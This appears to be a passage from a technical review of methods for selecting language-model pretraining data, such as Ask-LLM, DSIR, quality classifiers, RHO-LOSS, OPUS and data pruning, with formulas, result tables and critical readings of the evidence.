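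He et al. trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens of Common Crawl text. Average accuracy on 12 tasks was 36.8% with random sampling, 37.4% after deduplication with MinHash and 38.6% with soft deduplication. The MinHash version came from a separate dataset with additional cleaning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of deduplication. But soft deduplication also helped on two corpora that other developers had already strictly deduplicated, where models reached the same perplexity in 26–39% fewer steps. That gain seems more likely to have come from favouring less predictable text than from removing copies.

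### A benchmark of 22 selection methods

Sachdeva and colleagues compared 22 methods of selecting data from C4. They trained T5 models with 60 million and 800 million parameters. T5 models use one part of the network to read text and another to write an answer. Each method selected 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of C4's 184 billion tokens. Every model trained on 524 billion tokens in total, which means 2.8 passes over the full corpus or 28 passes over a 10% selection. The researchers did 220 pre-training runs and evaluated the models on 111 tasks after fine-tuning.

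Sachdeva and colleagues developed Ask-LLM, which scores a document by the probability that a language model answers "yes" when asked whether it is informative, and keeps the documents with the highest scores. The prompt defines an informative document as well formatted, with some usable knowledge of the world and no harmful content. They found that asking for a numerical rating instead gave poorly calibrated scores. Google's Gemma 3 developers used a variant of Ask-LLM to reduce low-quality text in their corpus.

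To summarise many tasks in one number, Sachdeva and colleagues use effective model size. For each task, they fit a curve to the results of ordinary T5 models of four sizes trained on all of C4:

model size = A + exp(B + C · performance)

They then read off the size of the ordinary model that would match the new model's performance on each task, and take the median. If a model with 800 million parameters has an effective size of 1.5 billion, selecting the data helped about as much as nearly doubling the model's size.

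The table shows the results for the larger model with a 10% selection. The low-perplexity results come from using the smallest of five reference models, and the Ask-LLM results come from using Gemma-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters. The classifier and DSIR both select text that resembles Wikipedia and books.

| Selection | Effective size | GLUE | SQuAD | MMLU | BBH | Reasoning | Question answering |
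|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | 800M | 88.2 | 86.7 | 40.7 | 33.6 | 21.6 | 73.0 |
| Random | 713M | 88.4 | 85.9 | 41.8 | 33.6 | 20.6 | 71.5 |
| Inverse density | 802M | 88.0 | 86.9 | 42.6 | 35.5 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Prototype pruning | 423M | 87.7 | 86.6 | 36.7 | 33.0 | 17.6 | 66.0 |
| Lowest perplexity | 301M | 87.6 | 85.2 | 36.8 | 33.8 | 17.7 | 60.9 |
| DSIR | 476M | 87.3 | 85.4 | 39.8 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 65.0 |
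| Classifier | 797M | 88.7 | 87.7 | 40.5 | 35.0 | 20.2 | 65.4 |
| Ask-LLM | 1.5B | 88.2 | 87.8 | 44.2 | 37.1 | 22.7 | 78.2 |

Ask-LLM performs best, matching or beating the full corpus in every column. Some of the other gaps look larger than they are when measured by effective size. The GLUE scores are all within 1.4 points of each other, while the effective sizes differ by a factor of five.

The perplexity filter that did poorly kept the most probable text, which Marion and colleagues and Ankner and colleagues also found to be the worst choice. The result doesn't show how well keeping a middle band of perplexity would have worked. The difference in size between the scoring models also favours Ask-LLM in this table, but it probably doesn't explain Ask-LLM's lead. Even with the second-smallest scoring model, Ask-LLM beat perplexity filters at most selection rates, whichever of the five reference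 models they used.

Ask-LLM's advantage was largest for small selections. When the methods kept 60% or more of the corpus, several others came very close to it. Rating the data also takes a lot of compute. Scoring C4 with a rater that has mid-range compute needs took 42% as much accelerator time as training the 800-million-parameter model. Sachdeva and colleagues estimate that the selection can shorten training by 44%, so total accelerator time falls by only about 2% unless developers reuse the scores.

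Sachdeva and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark has important limits. Most current language models use a different design from T5, the tests covered only one corpus, and none involved code.

### Why the density result is doubtful

Sachdeva and colleagues also used Kendall's tau to compare how the methods rank 500,000 documents. Tau is the share of document pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Perplexity rankings from T5 models of different sizes agreed well (0.63 to 0.84), while Ask-LLM and perplexity rankings were almost unrelated (−0.05 to 0.08). Tau between the density ranking and every other ranking was within 0.01 of zero.

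They conclude that the methods select for very different things. This is convincing for Ask-LLM and perplexity, since an informative document can be either easy or hard to predict. It is less convincing for density. SemDeDup's score depends on how close a document is to its nearest neighbour in the cluster, and it used the same embeddings, so a working density score should correlate with it at least a little, positively or negatively. The density scores also had no measurable relation to topic, although some topics are presumably more crowded than others.

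One possible explanation is that the density sampler was nearly a random sampler, in which case the gap between 802 and 713 million would be mostly chance. In the paper's histogram, density scores run only from about 1.5 × 10⁸ to 1.75 × 10⁸, so the most isolated document would have been only about 17% more likely to be selected than the most crowded one. If these scores are raw averages of the bucket counts, a typical pair of documents shared a bucket more than 40% of the time, which means the bandwidth was very wide. The results on individual tasks are consistent with this explanation, since density sampling beat random selection in three of the six columns and lost in the other three.

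In a later test with similar results, *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.1 billion parameters and a more common design on 60 billion tokens of deduplicated web text. Density sampling averaged 47.5% on seven tasks with half of the pool and 48.0% with 40% of it, while random selection averaged 47.7% in both comparisons. So inverse-density sampling has a sound mathematical basis, but there is no good evidence yet that it produces better language models than random selection.

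### Measuring the diversity of a whole selection

Two methods from 2026 replace local density with a measure of how varied the whole selection is. Both beat random selection by 0.4 to 1.3 points on average.

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Spokes*, maximise the Vendi score. To compute it, they build a table of the similarities between all selected items, take its eigenvalues, scale them to add up to 1, and calculate the exponential of their entropy:

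Vendi = exp( −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ )

The result is roughly the number of distinct items. A set of 100 identical documents scores 1, a set of ten unrelated documents with ten copies each scores 10, and a set of 100 unrelated documents scores 100.

Lee and colleagues compare documents by their gradients rather than their embeddings. A document's gradient describes how training on it would change the parameters of a small language model, and two documents count as similar if they would change the model in the same way. There are too many possible subsets to compare one by one, so the method gives each document a weight, adjusts the weights step by step to increase the objective, and keeps the documents with the largest weights. The objective can also include a quality score.

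The models had 1 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens, about half of each pool. The DCLM pool had been filtered more strictly than the FineWeb pool. The table gives average scores on ten tasks.

| Selection | DCLM | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.5 | 45.1 |
| SemDeDup | 52.5 | 44.0 |
| Diversity only | 52.9 | 45.6 |
| Quality only | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Quality and diversity | 54.0 | 46.5 |

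SemDeDup did no better than random selection on DCLM and did worse on FineWeb, probably because Lee and colleagues loosened its threshold until it removed half of each pool, including many documents that weren't duplicates. Selecting for diversity alone gained only 0.4 and 0.5 points over random selection, which is within the variation that Meng and colleagues saw between runs of similar models.

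Combining quality and diversity did best, but on FineWeb much of its lead over the quality filter alone comes from one task. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the quality filter scored 49.5, compared with 64.1 for random selection. Without BoolQ, the quality filter would beat random selection by 1.1 points, and adding diversity would gain another 0.6 points instead of 1.9.

Ma and colleagues use leverage scores, which are high for documents that point in a direction the selection lacks. Let X be the matrix of the n embeddings selected so far, z the embedding of a candidate, λ a small constant and I the identity matrix. The score is

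ℓ(z) = zᵀ ( XᵀX/n + λI )⁻¹ z

Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, and the documents chosen so far have 90% of their squared length along the first and 10% along the second. Ignoring λ, a candidate along the first dimension scores 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1, and one along the second scores 1/0.1 = 10. The method works through the pool in batches of about a thousand documents. In each batch, it starts with a few random documents, then repeatedly adds the highest-scoring candidates and updates the matrix.

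Leverage sampling averaged 48.2% with half of the pool and 48.9% with 40%, compared with 47.7% for random selection. The pool had already been deduplicated, so this improvement is in addition to any gain from deduplication. A quality classifier scored higher on these tasks, at 50.2% with 40% of the pool.

The methods ranked differently on code. Ma and colleagues measured loss on programming problems in bits per byte, where lower is better. For models trained only on web text, the loss was 2.73 with random selection, 2.67 when the quality classifier chose 40% of the pool and 2.56 when leverage sampling chose 40%. The classifier had favoured explanatory text and dropped many pages with code. When they replaced 30% of the training text with code, the losses fell to 0.64, 0.64 and 0.62, and the differences between methods shrank. With that mixture, leverage sampling that kept half of the web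 pool no longer beat random selection on the language tasks, scoring 49.2% against 49.3%.

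## Can comparing two models tell useful examples from noise?

A garbled page and a good article on an obscure subject can have the same perplexity and equally few neighbours, so neither score separates them. Comparing the first model with a second one that has trained on text about the subject can separate them, because the second model predicts the article much better but the garbled page no better. Subtracting one model's loss from the other's cancels the entropy of the text, as in Ren and colleagues' likelihood ratio.

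The difference between two models' scores for an example means different things depending on which models developers compare. Comparing a model of the text they want with a model of the pool shows how closely the example resembles the text they want. Comparing a model in training with one that has already learned from similar data estimates how much the model in training still has to learn from the example.

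### Cross-entropy difference

Moore and Lewis found that their filter for parliamentary text worked much better with a second model. They scored each sentence s by

score(s) = H_I(s) − H_N(s)

Here H_I(s) is the loss per word under a model trained on the wanted text, and H_N(s) is the loss per word under a model trained on a random sample of the pool. They kept the sentences with the lowest scores. The invented numbers below show the effect of the second term.

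| Sentence | Loss, wanted-text model | Loss, pool model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thank you very much." | 3.0 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| A remark on fishing quotas | 6.0 | 8.5 | −2.5 |
| A football result | 9.0 | 6.5 | +2.5 |
| Random characters | 12.0 | 12.0 | 0 |

A filter that uses only the wanted-text model would rank the thanks first, because such phrases are easy to predict in any corpus. Ranking by the difference puts the fishing quotas first. The random characters score 0, a better score than the football result gets, so only a threshold of 0 or lower removes them.

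Moore and Lewis justify the score with Bayes' theorem. Suppose that a hidden part of the pool has the same distribution as the wanted text. The probability that sentence s belongs to it is

P(wanted | s) = P(s | wanted) · P(wanted) / P(s | pool)

Nobody knows P(wanted), the size of the hidden part, but it is the same for every sentence, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The ranking depends only on the ratio of the two models' probabilities. The logarithm of that ratio is the difference between the two total losses.

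Dividing by length was essential. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the logarithm of the ratio had a correlation of −0.92 with sentence length. Ranking by the ratio favoured very short sentences and did not significantly beat random selection. The difference per word had almost no correlation with length (0.04).

A language model trained on the best selection, which contained less than 7% of the news corpus, had a perplexity of 101 on parliamentary text, compared with 124 for the best single-model filter and 135 for the whole corpus. Moore and Lewis had not tested the method in a translation system. Axelrod (2015), in *Data Selection with Fewer Words*, later reported that translation systems trained on the best 1–20% of the data are smaller and faster, and often better.

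Like perplexity, the difference takes no account of repetition. Axelrod presents his later method, which does, as an improvement on it.

### Density ratios from word counts and classifiers

Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, replace the two language models with word counts. Their method, DSIR, has four steps:

1. List the words and pairs of adjacent words in each document, hash each of them into one of 10,000 buckets, and count how many fall into each bucket.
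2. Estimate each bucket's share of the target text and its share of the pool.
3. Multiply the shares of the buckets that a document uses, once for the target and once for the pool, and divide the first product by the second. This ratio is the document's weight.
4. Draw documents at random without replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights.

Selecting 100 million documents from the Pile this way took 4.5 hours on one machine with 96 processor cores.

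Quality classifiers estimate the same kind of ratio. Developers take equal numbers of documents from a high-quality set and from the pool, and train a classifier to tell them apart. For a document x, the best possible classifier would output

s(x) = p_HQ(x) / ( p_HQ(x) + p_pool(x) )

where p_HQ and p_pool are the probabilities of the document under the two sources. Its odds are then a density ratio:

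s(x) / (1 − s(x)) = p_HQ(x) / p_pool(x)

A score of 0.75 gives odds of 3, so the document is three times as probable in the high-quality set as in the pool. The logarithm of the odds is Moore and Lewis's difference with the sign reversed and without the division by length. Training on unequal numbers of documents from the two sets would multiply all the odds by the same constant, so the ranking would not change.

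Real classifiers only approximate this ratio, because they work from word counts or embeddings and miss whatever those leave out. The compute they need varies widely. *MiniCPM4* (2025) estimates that scoring 15 trillion tokens takes about 6,000 GPU hours with a classifier based on a language model, and under 1,000 hours with fastText on an 80-CPU server.

The developers of GPT-3 added noise to their classifier's threshold to keep the selection varied. They kept a document if its score s(x) exceeded 1 − β, drawing β for each document from a Pareto distribution, which gives mostly small values and a few large ones. If the distribution starts at 0 and has the usual shape parameter of 9, a document scoring 0.9 has a 42% chance of selection and one scoring 0.5 has a 3% chance. Xie and colleagues object that nobody knows how much noise is right. *DsDm* (2024) followed GPT-3's procedure for setting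 the parameter on a different corpus and got 12, which lowers the two chances to 32% and 1%.

Xie and colleagues compared these options by further training RoBERTa, an existing language model, on 25 million passages from the Pile. For each of eight classification datasets, they selected passages that resembled its texts, trained the model on them, and then fine-tuned it on the dataset. The table gives the average F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives found.

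| Further training on | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.20 |
| Random passages | 82.58 |
| Classifier with a noisy threshold | 82.88 |
| Resampling by the classifier's odds | 83.15 |
| Text curated by experts | 83.46 |
| Highest classifier scores | 83.65 |
| DSIR | 83.76 |

The last three are too close to tell apart, since scores on one of the eight datasets had standard deviations of 4 to 8 points between runs. The choice of target mattered more, as using the least suitable of the eight selections for each dataset lowered F1 by 6% on average.

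For general-purpose models trained from scratch, with Wikipedia and books as the target, DSIR beat both random selection and the noisy classifier by 2–2.5% on GLUE. In other groups' tests, it beat random selection on Dolma (Seo and colleagues) but did clearly worse than random on C4 (Sachdeva and colleagues).

### Better task scores without closer resemblance

DSIR and quality classifiers use similar ratios differently. DSIR resamples the pool, multiplying each document's density p_pool by p_HQ/p_pool. This gives p_HQ, so the selected documents follow the same distribution as the high-quality set. Quality classifiers use a threshold, keeping every document with a ratio above it and dropping the rest. The invented example below has three kinds of document.

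| Kind of document | Share of pool | Share of high-quality set | Ratio | Share after resampling | Share of top 1% by ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step explanations | 1% | 20% | 20 | 20% | 100% |
| News and reference | 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 50% | 0% |
| Chat | 79% | 30% | 0.38 | 30% | 0% |

The top 1% would contain only explanations, so a model trained on it could easily have a higher loss on the other 80% of the high-quality set than a model trained on the unfiltered pool.

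Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. They trained models with 350 million parameters on selections from RedPajama-V2, a web corpus of 32 trillion tokens, using classifiers with several high-quality sets. As they tightened the filter, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, generally rose, but loss on the high-quality set itself usually fell and then rose. For two of the sets, this loss was higher with the strictest filters than without any filter.

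They then divided one high-quality set into tenths by classifier score. Tightening the filter steadily lowered the loss on the top tenth and sharply raised it on the bottom tenth. The top tenths' embeddings were also closer to those of the ARC-Easy questions. So the classifier had in effect filtered the high-quality set as well as the pool, and the part it scored highest happened to suit the test.

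Among documents above the threshold, the formula selects in proportion to p_HQ divided by the ratio, so the documents just above the threshold gain most relative to their share of the high-quality set. The filtering comes from removing the documents below the threshold. The paper describes the method a little differently, as giving more weight to high-quality documents that are far from the pool.

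A comparison with importance resampling supports their explanation. When the high-quality set was OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with answers, resampling gave lower loss on that set, but the classifier gave better accuracy on ARC-Easy. When the high-quality set was ARC-Easy itself, resampling did better on both measures. Resampling to match the high-quality set therefore works well when that set is the task itself, but a classifier can do better when the set is only a rough substitute for the task.

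Nait Saada and colleagues also report that training on filtered data can work better than training on the high-quality set, even when that set is large enough to train on. A model trained on the set reached 50.1% accuracy, and one trained on data selected to resemble it reached 53.8%. But their high-quality set was the top 20% of the web corpus as ranked by one classifier, and the selected data was the top 1% as ranked by another. The experiment is therefore closer to comparing a loose filter with a strict one than to testing filtered data against hand-curated text.

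Very strict filtering can also hurt performance. With a mathematics corpus as the high-quality set, accuracy dropped at the strictest setting, perhaps because the selected text was too specialised. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) cites Gao (2021), which found that aggressive filtering can lower results on a wide range of tasks because the filter's objective represents those tasks poorly.

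### Reducible holdout loss

All these scores stay fixed during training, although an example becomes less useful once the model has learned it. In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning, and Not Yet Learnt*, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) proposed a score that changes as the model learns, called reducible holdout loss (RHO-LOSS).

Their aim is to find the example that would most reduce the loss on held-out data if the model trained on it next. Xing and colleagues' influence scores measure this directly, but Mindermann and colleagues derive a shortcut. Let D be the data used so far, H the held-out data, and (x, y) a candidate with input x and label y. The joint probability of the candidate's label and the held-out labels is the same in whichever order one multiplies it out:

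p(y | x, D) · p(H | D, (x, y)) = p(H | D) · p(y | x, D, H)

Taking logarithms, rearranging, and writing L for −log p gives

log p(H | D, (x, y)) = log p(H | D) + L(y | x, D) − L(y | x, D, H)

The left side says how well the model would predict the held-out data after learning the candidate. The first term on the right is the same for every candidate, so the best candidate has the largest value of

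L(y | x, D) − L(y | x, D, H)

In other words, the example that would help most with the held-out data is the one that the held-out data would help most with.

This result holds exactly for ideal Bayesian learning, which is impractical for neural networks. Mindermann and colleagues therefore make three approximations:

1. They train an ordinary network by gradient descent instead of averaging over all plausible networks.
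2. They replace the model trained on both D and H with one trained only on H, so they can compute its losses once, before the main training starts.
3. They use a smaller network for this holdout model.

The practical score is the current model's loss minus the holdout model's loss. To test how much the approximations change the ranking, the paper adds them one at a time on a set of handwritten digits, starting from a computationally demanding method close to the ideal. The rank correlation with that method, which would be 1 for identical rankings, was about 0.75 after the first approximation, 0.63 after the second and 0.51 after the third. The paper concludes that the approximated method still selects similar examples, but 0.51 is only moderate agreement. Some of the disagreement arises because models that train on different selections become less alike.

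An example with three documents shows how the score works.

| Document | Current loss | Holdout model's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate of a page already learned | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Garbled text | 8.0 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| Learnable new document | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Selecting by the largest difference between the two models' losses picks the new document. Selecting by highest current loss would instead pick the garbled text, and selecting by lowest would pick the duplicate. Once training has lowered the new document's loss to 2.6, its score is also 0.1 and other documents take its place.

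If the holdout set consists of text developers want and the current model has trained only on a sample of the pool, this score is essentially Moore and Lewis's difference with the sign reversed. Unlike in Moore and Lewis's method, the current model keeps learning.

The score can be low for a good document on a subject missing from the held-out data, because its losses can be 8.0 and 7.9, just like those of the garbled text. Mindermann and colleagues regard this as desirable, because such examples matter little for the average test case. In their test on an image set in which 80% of the pictures came from 20 of 100 classes, selecting by loss took more pictures from the rare classes than random selection did, and RHO-LOSS took somewhat fewer.

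### Fewer steps on noisy images

At each training step, RHO-LOSS draws a large random batch, scores every example in it, and trains on the top tenth. The main test used Clothing-1M, a collection of more than a million web images of clothes in 14 classes, many with wrong labels. The method needed 18 times fewer steps than random selection to reach the same accuracy, averaged over five network designs. With ResNet-50, one of the five designs, it reached a final accuracy of 72%, compared with 70% for random selection.

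The table compares the full score's final accuracy with that of simpler rules, including each half of the score on its own. The last column uses CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels randomly switched.

| Selection rule | Clothing-1M | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with switched labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70% | 87% | 85% |
| Highest current loss | 65% | 90% | 28% |
| Lowest holdout-model loss | 48% | 60% | 62% |
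| Difference (RHO-LOSS) | 72% | 91% | 91% |

The results of selecting by each loss alone are strong evidence that the subtraction matters. Selecting by current loss helped on clean data but did great harm when a few labels were wrong, because wrongly labelled pictures have high loss. Selecting by the holdout model's loss avoided those pictures but kept choosing easy ones.

The 18-fold figure counts training steps, and each step takes more computation than usual. Scoring an example takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so scoring ten examples for every one kept adds about 3.3 times the computation of an ordinary step, for a total of 4.3. Taking 18 times fewer steps would therefore require about 4 times less computation. Mindermann and colleagues measured a 2.7-fold reduction when they included the training of the holdout model. They argue that the number of steps matters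 more to developers with many machines, since spare machines can score examples in parallel.

The setting was also favourable because the data was noisy and repetitive and the networks had already trained on ImageNet. On clean data the savings were mostly smaller. Reaching 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 took 39 passes over the data instead of 79, and reaching 40% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, took 48 instead of 65. With one older network design, the method brought no speedup on CIFAR-10.

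The holdout model could be weak. On Clothing-1M, a single holdout model worked for all five designs even though it had trained on a tenth of the data and reached only 62% accuracy. The holdout model only has to have higher loss on bad examples than on good ones, which is much easier than classifying well.

### A fixed order for language models

Large language models make the scoring cost harder to bear, because every candidate has to pass through the large model. Fan and Jaggi (2023), in *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining*, avoid this by taking both losses from one small model, at different stages of its training:

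learnability = L_early − L_late

Text scores high if the small model learned it between the two stages, and low if the model had already learned it by the first stage or never learned it. The main model starts with the highest-scoring text, and the selection gradually widens until it includes everything.

Fan and Jaggi used a small model with 82 million parameters to order the data for a main model with 124 million, and trained each for 10,000 steps. The data came from seven sources, including web pages, books, code and scientific papers. In the best version, the main model started with the top half of each source and reached the full set after 5,000 steps. The logarithm of its perplexity on held-out text was 3.794, compared with 3.810 for random order, so its perplexity was about 1.6% lower. Five of the six versions they tried beat random order. Reversing the order made perplexity worse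 every time.

They also report better accuracy for the curriculum models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing would score 25%. The model trained in random order scored 22.9%, the curriculum models scored 23.2–26.9%, and the models trained in reverse order scored 24.7–26.9%. These results are too close to chance to mean much, and the reverse-order models improved just as much as the curriculum models.

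Ranking text from all sources together caused a different problem. When Fan and Jaggi did this, the highest-scoring text came mostly from web pages and Wikipedia, and perplexity improved on four sources but worsened on scientific papers, GitHub code and a question-and-answer site. Subtracting one loss from another cancels the entropy, but the difference still depends on the kind of text because a model can have more to learn about one kind than another.

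The method needs no extra passes through the main model, but training the small model takes about two-thirds as much computation as training the main one for the same number of steps and batch size. That is a lot for a 1.6% improvement. The method would be worth the extra computation if an equally small model could order the data for a much larger one, which Fan and Jaggi left for future work.

### Single tokens and whole batches

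One document can contain both learnable and unlearnable tokens, so Rho-1, a 2024 method, compares the two models' losses on each token. It trains the reference model on curated text, then trains the main model only on the tokens where its loss most exceeds the reference model's.

Suppose a sentence in a repair manual contains a common word, a digit of a serial number and a technical term. Their losses are 0.4, 3.3 and 9.0 bits under the current model and 0.3, 3.3 and 4.0 bits under the reference model, so the differences are 0.1, 0 and 5.0 bits. Training would use only the loss on the technical term. A filter for whole documents would have to keep or discard all three tokens together.

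The model still has to process the ignored tokens because they provide context for later ones, so selecting tokens saves little computation on each document. The benefit has to come from the model learning more from each document.

JEST, another 2024 method, scores groups of examples instead. It trains models to match images with captions, where the difficulty of an example depends on the rest of the batch. A photograph of a brown terrier is easy to match if the other captions describe cars, and harder if one describes a black terrier. Adding up separate scores would miss this effect. JEST builds each batch in stages, choosing further examples according to how they change the difference in loss for the whole batch.

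### Selection at every training step

Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *OPUS*, have the same aim as RHO-LOSS but estimate the value of an example from gradients instead of two losses. At every step, their method looks at a few dozen text sequences and keeps half of them. The score of a candidate z is approximately

U(z) = η ⟨u(z), g⟩ − η² ⟨u(z), G⟩

Here g is the gradient of the loss on a small guiding set, u(z) is candidate z's gradient after the optimizer transforms it, η is the learning rate, and the angle brackets measure how closely two directions agree. The first term is high if training on z would reduce the loss on the guiding set. G is the sum of the transformed gradients of the examples already chosen for the batch, so the second term penalises candidates that would repeat those examples' effect. The method then samples candidates at random, favouring those with high scores.

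The optimizer is the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the model. Earlier methods compared raw gradients, but the common optimizer AdamW and the newer Muon both alter them substantially before updating the model.

Scoring this way would normally make training more than 3.5 times slower. Wang and colleagues compress the gradients and score only 512 tokens of each sequence, which reduces the added computation to a reported 4.7%. Developers have to build the guiding set separately by embedding documents from the training corpus, comparing them with benchmark questions, and selecting the 30 million tokens that most resemble those questions.

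The researchers trained models with 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens of FineWeb and tested them on ten benchmarks. They also ran several older methods, so the study is a useful independent check on those methods.

| Average score | 774M, Muon | 1.5B, Muon | 774M, AdamW | 1.5B, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 39.7 | 40.3 | 39.3 | 40.4 |
| Highest current loss | 39.1 | 39.8 | 38.9 | 40.4 |
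| DSIR | 39.5 | 40.7 | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| DCLM classifier | 39.9 | 40.6 | 39.8 | 39.5 |
| OPUS | 40.3 | 41.8 | 41.4 | 41.0 |
| Random, 60 billion tokens | 40.1 | 41.3 | 39.6 | 41.3 |

(For the highest-loss rule with the larger model and AdamW, the paper prints an average of 40.0, but the ten individual scores average 40.4.)

DSIR and the DCLM classifier scored within a point of random selection and fell below it in some columns. GREATS, an earlier method that compares raw gradients, did worse than random selection in three of the four settings. Selecting the examples with the highest current loss never clearly helped, which agrees with the results on images.

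OPUS beat random selection in all four settings, by between 0.5 and 2.1 points. The paper's headline figure is a gain of 2.2 points for the larger model on FineWeb, but the table lists gains of only 1.5 and 0.7 for that model. The 1.5-point gain falls to 0.3 without one small benchmark, the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which a model has to work out what a pronoun refers to. The scores on that benchmark correspond to 50 correct answers out of 104 with OPUS and 38 with random selection. Every question has two options, so guessing would get about 52 right.

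The ranking in the paper's tests of the method's components also depends on the pronoun benchmark. With the larger model and Muon, the full method averaged 41.8, compared with 41.0 for guiding the selection with ordinary held-out text and 40.5 for always taking the highest-scoring candidates. Without the pronoun benchmark, the gain over random selection is 0.3 points for the full method, 0.7 for the ordinary guiding text and 0.2 for always taking the highest scores. These results don't show that a guiding set modelled on the benchmarks is better than ordinary text.

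The results from changing the settings also suggest a lot of noise. Compressing the gradients less should have made the scores more accurate, but with the smaller model and Muon, the average fell from 40.3 to 39.3, below random selection.

Some of the evidence is better. The smaller model's 2.1-point gain with AdamW is spread over most of the benchmarks. The larger model trained with Muon averaged 40.1 on six further tests that the researchers had not used to build the guiding set, compared with 38.1 for random selection, although half of that gain again came from one test.

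Wang and colleagues also report that, on the educational corpus FineWeb-Edu, OPUS reached the same loss with 17 billion tokens as random selection did with 60 billion. OPUS selected only from documents with a middling quality score, while random selection drew from documents with higher scores. Wang and colleagues describe this as a handicap for OPUS, but it may have been an advantage for this measurement. Documents with the middling score make up 60% of the corpus, so if the held-out text has the same mix, OPUS trained on text more like the held-out text than random selection did.

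## How do data and compute change which examples are worth keeping?

A filter that suits a short training run can be wrong for a long one, because a strict filter leaves less text and a longer run repeats it more often. At some point, the model would learn more from new text of lower quality. The choice of examples also depends on the size of the pool, because a model trained on little data needs different examples from one trained on plenty.

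### Hard examples or easy ones

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, studied the effect of pool size in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. Each example x is a list of N random numbers. A fixed list of N numbers T, called the teacher, gives x the label +1 or −1 according to the sign of T · x, so the two labels lie on either side of a flat boundary. A student with N parameters has to find that boundary from labelled examples. The selection has four steps:

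1. Train a first student, the probe, briefly on the whole pool.
2. Compute each example's margin, which is its distance from the probe's boundary, counted as negative if the probe gets the label wrong.
3. Keep a fraction f of the pool, either the examples with the smallest margins (hard) or those with the largest (easy).
4. Train a new student on the examples kept.

Keeping the hard examples works much better than random selection when the pool is large compared with N. When the pool is small, hard examples do worse than random ones, and easy examples are the better choice.

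A rough calculation shows why easy examples help when data is scarce. Let the inputs have N = 200 dimensions, and keep 100 examples from a pool of 500. Take a crude student that multiplies each example by its label and adds up the results. If the probe's ranking is perfect, each example adds its margin in the teacher's direction and random noise in the other 199 directions. The total noise has a length of about √(100 × 199) ≈ 141, whether the examples are easy or hard.

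| Examples kept | Mean margin | Total in teacher's direction | Angle between student and teacher | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest 100 | 0.13 | 13 | 85° | 47% |
| Random 100 | 0.80 | 80 | 61° | 34% |
| Easiest 100 | 1.75 | 175 | 39° | 22% |

Trained on the hardest examples, this student does little better than guessing, which would give an error of 50%. Sorscher and colleagues used a better student but similarly explain that easy examples show roughly where the decision boundary lies, and hard ones fill in the detail.

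With plenty of data, a model soon learns roughly where the boundary between classes lies, and most examples become redundant. Suppose a model has to find a threshold between 0 and 1 from 1,000 random labelled points. Only the nearest point on each side of the threshold matters, so a filter for hard examples would keep those two and discard the other 998, which add nothing.

### Beating the power law

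Test error usually falls slowly, as a power of the amount of data. Sorscher and colleagues note that going from 3% to 2% error might take ten times as many examples. In their model, error is inversely proportional to the number of randomly chosen examples, because each new example adds less information than the one before. If the examples are instead well-chosen hard ones, each keeps adding about 1 nat (1.44 bits) of information, and error falls at least exponentially with the number kept.

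This result holds only if the fraction of examples kept shrinks as the pool grows. If the fraction is fixed, the error eventually goes back to falling as 1/n. The exponential improvement is also in the number of examples the student trains on, not the number collected. In the threshold example, the student needs only two points, but finding two points that close together took a pool of 1,000.

The ranking must be nearly perfect as well. If the probe's boundary is 10° away from the teacher's, there is nothing to gain from keeping less than 24% of a large pool. At 20°, the limit is 46%. The most striking version of the result assumes a perfect ranking, which would require a probe that already has the boundary that training is meant to find.

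Experiments on images supported the main predictions. For a classifier trained on parts of CIFAR-10, the best examples to keep again switched from easy to hard as the pool grew. On CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet, error fell faster than a power law when Sorscher and colleagues pruned larger datasets more aggressively. A model pre-trained on a large image collection could be fine-tuned on 10% of CIFAR-10 with no loss of accuracy.

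The savings on ImageNet were smaller. Only a few of the ten scores tested could pick out about 80% of the images and still match the accuracy of training on the full dataset. Selecting images with any of the scores also made rare classes rarer, which hurt accuracy until the researchers partly rebalanced the classes.

The advice to keep hard examples has not carried over well to language models. In the theory, the teacher's labels are always correct, so hard examples are always informative, but a web page can be hard to predict because it is garbled. EL2N, the score used for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, did no better than random selection on web text in Marion and colleagues' tests. Prototype pruning did much worse than random selection in Sachdeva and colleagues' benchmark. Web text also has no ready-made classes to rebalance.

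### What a cut-off removes for good

A fixed cut-off selects examples from only one region of the data, however much data is collected. Ayed and Hayou (2023) formalize this problem in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*. They call a selection method valid if a model trained on the selection approaches the best possible model as the pool grows without limit. Random selection is always valid. For two-class problems and sufficiently flexible models, they prove that every score that depends on the label is invalid below some selection rate. They also prove that for any score, there is some data distribution on which it is invalid at low selection rates.

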